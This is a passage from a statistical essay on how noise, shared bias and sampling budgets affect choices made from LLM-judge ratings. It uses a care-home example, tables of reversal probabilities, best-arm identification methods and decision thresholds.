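Eight runs give only a rough estimate of s. With normal errors, the 95% confidence interval here is 1.9 to 5.9. With three runs, the true value could be six times the estimate. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which offers guarantees about how much measured biases can affect a model's scores, has the same weakness. A small sample of variations can make a judge look less sensitive than it is, and the guarantees do not cover unmeasured biases.

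Varying the wording also makes the average more accurate. Suppose the usual error variance of 8 consists of 6 from fresh random error in each run and 2 from the wording. Averaging eight runs with the same wording leaves a variance of 6/8 + 2 = 2.75, and the chance of a reversal is 3.5%. Using a different wording for each run leaves a variance of 1, and the chance falls to 0.1%. Wording can matter this much in practice, as Yagubyan found when rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

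*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) describes a method for finding individual verdicts that should be checked again. Several models vote on which of two answers is better, and the method gives each majority verdict a risk score without using the right answer. The score rises when the models' combined preference is close to even, when a model's confidence doesn't fit what the other models' answers predict, and when swapping the answers or changing the marking instructions shifts the preference. On five sets of test questions, an average of 27% of majority verdicts were wrong. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best competing method.

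The score can flag a verdict even when the vote is unanimous. In one case, all the models chose the wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to a change in order. But a wrong verdict can still get a low score if the models share a bias that none of these tests affects.

### Averaging repeated ratings

If the home rates each effect k times and uses the averages, the variance of the independent errors falls from 8 to 8/k. An error that repeats on every run does not shrink. The table shows the chance of a reversal with independent errors alone, and with an additional error of 0.5 points that all four ratings of a plan share and that stays the same from run to run:

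| Ratings per effect | Independent errors only | With the repeated shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 23% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 19% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14% |

With independent errors, three ratings per effect are enough to meet a 5% limit and five are enough for a 1% limit, but no number of ratings meets either limit with the shared error.

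The 14% floor is an average over many homes with different shared errors. In any one home the shared error is fixed, so with enough ratings the procedure will pick the same plan every time. That plan is the sitting room in 86% of homes and the outing in the other 14%, where more ratings only make a reversal more certain.

Averaging the ratings from several runs reverses fewer choices than taking a majority vote, because a vote counts a lead of 0.1 as much as a lead of 6. With independent errors, a majority vote of three runs reverses 5.7% of choices, compared with 3.3% for the average of the same three runs. Getting the reversal rate below 1% takes nine runs with voting and five with averaging.

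When a judge gives only verdicts, the only option is to take a majority vote over repeated trials. Yagubyan drew random subsets from 50 repeated verdicts and checked how often a subset's majority matched the majority of all 50, which measures stability rather than accuracy. Subsets of three verdicts matched 90% of the time, and it took 11 to reach 95%. If every task had been equally unstable, three would have been enough for 95%, but the harder tasks needed 15 verdicts to reach 90% and had not reached 95% even with 50. Yagubyan therefore suggests screening all comparisons with 5 to 10 trials and then running 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones.

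### When the bias could be larger than the margin

Suppose each plan's total could still be off by up to b points, however many ratings the home averages. In the worst case, the better plan's total is b too low and the rival's is b too high, so the measured margin is 2b smaller than the true one. If the true margin is smaller than 2b, no amount of sampling can guarantee the right choice. With b = 2, the true margin would have to be at least 4 points, and the sitting room's is only 3.

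The same limit applies to the home's observed lead. If that lead is less than 4 points, either plan could be better, even after averaging has removed all random error. Bias can also reduce a real advantage by up to 4 points, so the true margin must be above 8 to guarantee an observed lead above 4.

Even occasional faults can make b large. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) considers data in which arbitrary values replace a share ε of the observations. On a bounded scale, this can shift an option's average by up to ε times the length of the scale. If a fault affected 5% of ratings on a scale from −10 to +10, it could shift an average rating by up to 1 point. The total for four residents could then shift by up to 4 points, and the difference between two plans by up to 8. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021), Mukherjee,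 Chen and colleagues describe such averages as only partially identifiable, which means that even unlimited data would leave a range of possible values.

If the bias has no known limit and can differ between options, the model's ratings alone cannot show which option is best. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical scores but have different best options. In the care home, average totals of 8 and 9 could come from an accurate rater assessing a sitting room worth 8 points. They could also come from the rater that always puts the fourth resident's loss at −5, assessing a sitting room worth 12. In a simulation in the same paper, a procedure that used only a biased judge's scores never found the best option.

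The remedy is to have people check some of the ratings. An option's true average equals the model's average score plus the average gap between the human and model scores, and a sample of human checks can estimate that gap. A version of the simulation with human checks on every observation chose correctly, but at the high cost of 10,500 units. Checking only some is cheaper, but *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* warns that this can introduce a new bias if the model's scores determine which ratings people check.

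For example, the second resident would gain 4 points from the sitting room. Suppose a person corrects this rating only when it comes out above 4. This removes all the overestimates and none of the underestimates, so with σ = 1 the rating averages 3.6 instead of 4. Choosing at random which ratings to check avoids this problem.

Old ratings, such as those from an earlier version of a model, raise a similar difficulty because they may be biased. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove that no procedure can adapt to biased earlier data without a known limit on the bias. Given such a limit, their method needs about as many new observations as a standard method when the old data are misleading, and far fewer when they are helpful.

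### Where should extra ratings go?

When random error is the main problem and ratings are limited, the home should collect more ratings for some plans than for others. *Ranking and selection* is the branch of statistics that studies how to sample several options to find the best one. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem best-arm identification.

One well-known method is *optimal computing budget allocation*, which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in the 1990s for computer simulations. Let uᵢ be the noise in one estimate of option i's total, Δᵢ its distance behind the leader, and Nᵢ the number of times the procedure estimates it. For any two rivals i and j, the method sets

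Nᵢ / Nⱼ = (uᵢ/Δᵢ)² / (uⱼ/Δⱼ)²

The leader gets

N = u × √(sum over all rivals of (Nᵢ/uᵢ)²)

where u is the noise in one estimate of its own total. Noisy rivals and close rivals therefore get more of the budget. The leader usually gets the most, because its estimate enters every comparison.

Suppose the home compares the sitting room (12 points), the outing (9), the music session (9) and a noticeboard (3). A round of ratings covers all four residents under one plan, and the home can run 20 rounds. If each plan gets five rounds, the chance of a reversal is at most 1.8%. The formula gives the outing and the music session nine rounds each for every one it gives the noticeboard. Rounded to whole numbers, the sitting room gets seven rounds, the outing and the music session get six each, and the noticeboard gets one. The chance of a reversal is then at most 0.7%.

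In this example the true gaps were known. In practice the procedure has to estimate them from the ratings so far, and an unlucky start can make those estimates wrong. Suppose the first round puts the sitting room at 8, the outing at 9.2 and the music session at 9.0. The outing now looks best, with the music session 0.2 points behind and the sitting room 1.2 points behind. The formula then gives the music session 36 times as many rounds as the sitting room, so the sitting room, which is actually the best plan, gets few further ratings that could correct the error.

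*Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) shows that, with normally distributed errors of unknown size, the chance of a wrong choice does not fall exponentially as the budget grows if a procedure's division of samples among the options settles at the theoretical optimum. Reserving a fixed part of the budget for equal sampling restores the exponential fall. With three or more options, this combination can also do better than equal sampling alone. These results concern very large budgets, and Li and Wan note that methods based on the optimal division often perform well with small budgets. For the care home, a sensible compromise is to rate every plan a few times before concentrating on the close ones.

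An experiment with language models supports concentrating on close cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested ways of finding the best few answers in a pool. One method statistically corrected for GPT-4o-mini's bias and aimed comparisons at answers near the cut-off. It found 89% of the best answers after about 200 comparisons, while using all 870 comparisons with the same correction found only 76%. This gap somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 200 was the number of comparisons at which it did best.

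Even when ratings are concentrated, the winner's estimate still tends to be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) ran simulations with three options, and the chosen option's average was too high in every setting tested. If the winning plan also has to beat a fixed standard, the home should collect new ratings for that comparison.

### Accurate scores and accurate choices

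*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents a method that instead distributes ratings to make the largest error in any single score as small as possible. It gives each item ratings in proportion to the item's error variance. In tests on scores for chatbot answers, it reached the same accuracy as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many ratings.

A utilitarian choice depends on the difference between totals, so the goal is a small s. For two plans with independent errors, s is smallest when the number of ratings is proportional to each effect's standard deviation instead of its variance. Suppose the fourth resident's loss under A has a rating noise of 3, the other seven effects have a noise of 1, and the home can afford 80 ratings:

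| Number of ratings | For the noisy effect | For each other effect | Largest noise in any averaged rating | s | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.9% |
| Proportional to variance | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.9% |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 24 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0.4% |

Minimising the worst error gives exactly the same s as equal rating, whatever the variances are, because the other effects lose as much precision as the noisy ones gain.

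*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generalises the method to several measures of error. If the aim is to minimise the sum of squared errors, its formula gives the last row of the table, so it suits a choice between two totals. Neither method accounts for how far apart the options are, so both would give as much of the budget to the noticeboard as to an equally noisy close rival.

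Lee and colleagues also show how to choose among raters with different prices. Each item should go to the rater with the lowest product of price and error variance. A model that charges 3 cents per rating and has a variance of 1 is therefore a better choice than one that charges 1 cent and has a variance of 4. The rule assumes that every rater is correct on average, so it could wrongly favor a cheap model that made the same mistake every time.

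### When is another rating worth its cost?

Li and Wan distinguish three kinds of sampling procedure. The first samples until it reaches a required accuracy, the second gets the best result it can from a fixed budget, and the third weighs the resources used in sampling against the benefit of a better choice. A utilitarian should prefer the third if the resources and the benefit can both be expressed as welfare.

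Another run has value only if it might change the choice. Suppose, as before, that true differences between plans are typically as large as the noise of one run (τ = s = 2.83). The table shows how much a second run would reduce the expected loss if its errors are independent of those in the first. The conversion from points to money assumes that the plan costs $10,000 and that this sum buys 12 points of welfare elsewhere.

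| Lead after one run | Value of a second run, in points | Value in money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | $380 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | $240 |
| 3 | 0.05 | $44 |
| 6.6 | Under 0.001 | Under $1 |

Saha and colleagues give typical prices of a cent or less for a model's judgement and $5 for a person's, so eight ratings cost about 8 cents from a model or $40 from people. A second run of the model is worth buying in all four cases. A human run with the same noise would be well worth buying at a lead of 0.8 but barely worth it at a lead of 3.

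These values fall sharply when errors repeat from run to run. If half the error variance repeats on every run, a second run at a lead of 0.8 is worth 0.14 points instead of 0.29. If 95% repeats, it is worth 0.003 points, or about $3. At 8 cents, the run is still worth buying, but it hardly improves the choice. A home with more than a few dollars to spend would do better to pay for a different source of evidence.

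The table depends on a prior, which the home may not have. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, avoid the need for a prior by minimising the largest possible expected regret, including the cost of further research. Under their rule, the planner divides the observed lead by its standard error. If the result is above a threshold, the planner decides at once; otherwise, the planner pays for one more study before deciding. The threshold falls as the cost of the study rises.

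A threshold of 1.96, the usual mark of statistical significance, is right only if an equally precise new study costs 0.15% of the standard error. For the care home, that is 0.004 points, or about $3.50. Running the study with a model costs less, so the home should use a threshold above 1.96 for deciding when to stop running studies. Running it with people costs more, so the home should use a lower one. The rule assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that the only drawback of waiting is the price of the study.

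Epanomeritakis and Viviano also propose reporting the highest price at which another study would be worthwhile, which they call the *A-value*. It helps a planner who can investigate only some of many uncertain choices. If one choice has a lead of 3 points with noise of 3, and another has a lead of 30 with noise of 30, the evidence is equally weak in both, but the second choice's A-value is ten times as large because a mistake could lose ten times as much welfare. They calculated A-values for 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each would expand to $10 million. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. If a new study cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one.

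When options are very close, sampling needs a limit. If the sitting room were better by only 0.1 points, getting the reversal rate below 5% would take about 2,200 runs, or more than 17,000 ratings, and would reduce expected regret by less than 0.05 points. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) proposes a procedure with a maximum number of samples per option. If no option is clearly ahead by then, it stops and picks the one with the highest average.

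### Which gap should a threshold test?

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a small humanoid robot that uses a threshold to decide when to change course. About once a second, the robot predicts what would happen if it went to each of up to five places. It scores each prediction by how far the human, played by a second robot, would end up from a danger. If the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2, the robot goes to the place with the best score. Otherwise it continues towards its current goal.

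This rule works well when the choice makes no difference. In one experiment, the proxy human stood still in a safe place and ordered the robot to go to the dangerous one. After an order, the score counts only the human's safety, which was the same whatever the robot did. The gap between the options' scores was therefore zero, so the robot carried on and obeyed.

However, the gap between the best and worst scores doesn't show whether the best option is clearly best. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 easily pass the test with a gap of 0.80, although the top two are nearly tied. If the robot is already heading for the option with 0.89, overriding its goal gains almost nothing and could lead to the repeated switching that made Winfield's earlier robot too late to save anyone. A procedure should test the gap between the best option and the runner-up to find out whether the ratings identify the best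 option, and the gap between the best option and the current one to decide whether to change course.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grows with the number of options, even if the options are all equally good. If each score had random noise of 0.1, the scores of two equally good options would differ by 0.11 on average, but the highest and lowest of five would differ by 0.23 on average and would typically pass the threshold.

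### What to do with a close result

A threshold still leaves open what to do when the lead falls below it. Suppose the care home picks the leading plan if it is ahead by more than 2.83 points, which is the noise of one run. When the sitting room is truly better by 3 points, 46% of runs produce a smaller lead. The home's expected regret depends on how it handles those cases:

| What the home does when the lead is below 2.83 | Expected regret |
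|---|---|
| Picks the leading plan anyway | 0.43 |
| Keeps the current plan, which is the outing | 1.43 |
| Keeps the current plan, which is the sitting room | 0.06 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.74 |
| Asks a person who is right 95% of the time | 0.13, plus the cost of asking |

If each plan is equally likely to be the current one, keeping the current plan has an average regret of 0.74 points, the same as tossing a coin. Picking the leading plan does better than either, because it is still the right one in 73% of the close cases.

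Caution makes more sense when switching itself lowers welfare. Suppose changing plans causes a one-time loss of 2 points, the totals cover one year and the prior is the same as before. The best estimate of the true difference is half the observed lead, so the home should switch only if the new plan leads by more than 4 points. If the new plan would run for five years, the loss averages 0.4 points a year, and a lead of more than 0.8 points is enough. The threshold therefore depends on how long the benefit lasts as well as on the noise.

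Referring close cases to a person has the lowest regret in the table, except when the better plan happens to be in place already. It saves about 0.3 points per choice, or 0.67 points per referral, so at the prices above each referral is worth up to about $560. But the person must be right in more than 73% of these cases to do better than picking the leader. People may also find the cases hard, and they may repeat the model's mistakes if they see its ratings first.

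Another way to choose which cases to refer is to use the risk scores that Ba and colleagues developed. Accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher among the 80% of verdicts with the lowest risk than among all verdicts, and 12.2 points higher among the lowest-risk half. However, keeping only that half means sending the other half of the cases to people.

A planner who decides for many homes can also split them between the plans. Giving every home the plan that looks better minimizes expected regret, so splitting needs another justification, such as avoiding large losses. Kitagawa and colleagues' rule is designed for this purpose and is related to giving each plan a share of homes equal to the probability that it is better. In the first run of the care-home example, where the outing led by 0.8 points, shares set this way would give 58% of homes the outing and 42% the sitting room. The expected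 loss per home would be 0.78 points, compared with 0.61 if every home got the outing.

A stronger reason to split is to learn which plan works better. Suppose a planner responsible for 1,000 homes randomly assigns 100 to each plan and then measures how the residents fare. If homes on the same plan differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise of the comparison is 1.4 points and the chance of picking the worse plan for the other 800 homes is 1.7%. The 100 trial homes on the worse plan lose 300 points in total, and the expected loss for the other 800 is about 40. The combined loss of about 340 points is lower than the 430 the homes would lose on average if each followed a single run of the model. As long as the measurements are unbiased, the result doesn't depend on the model's errors.
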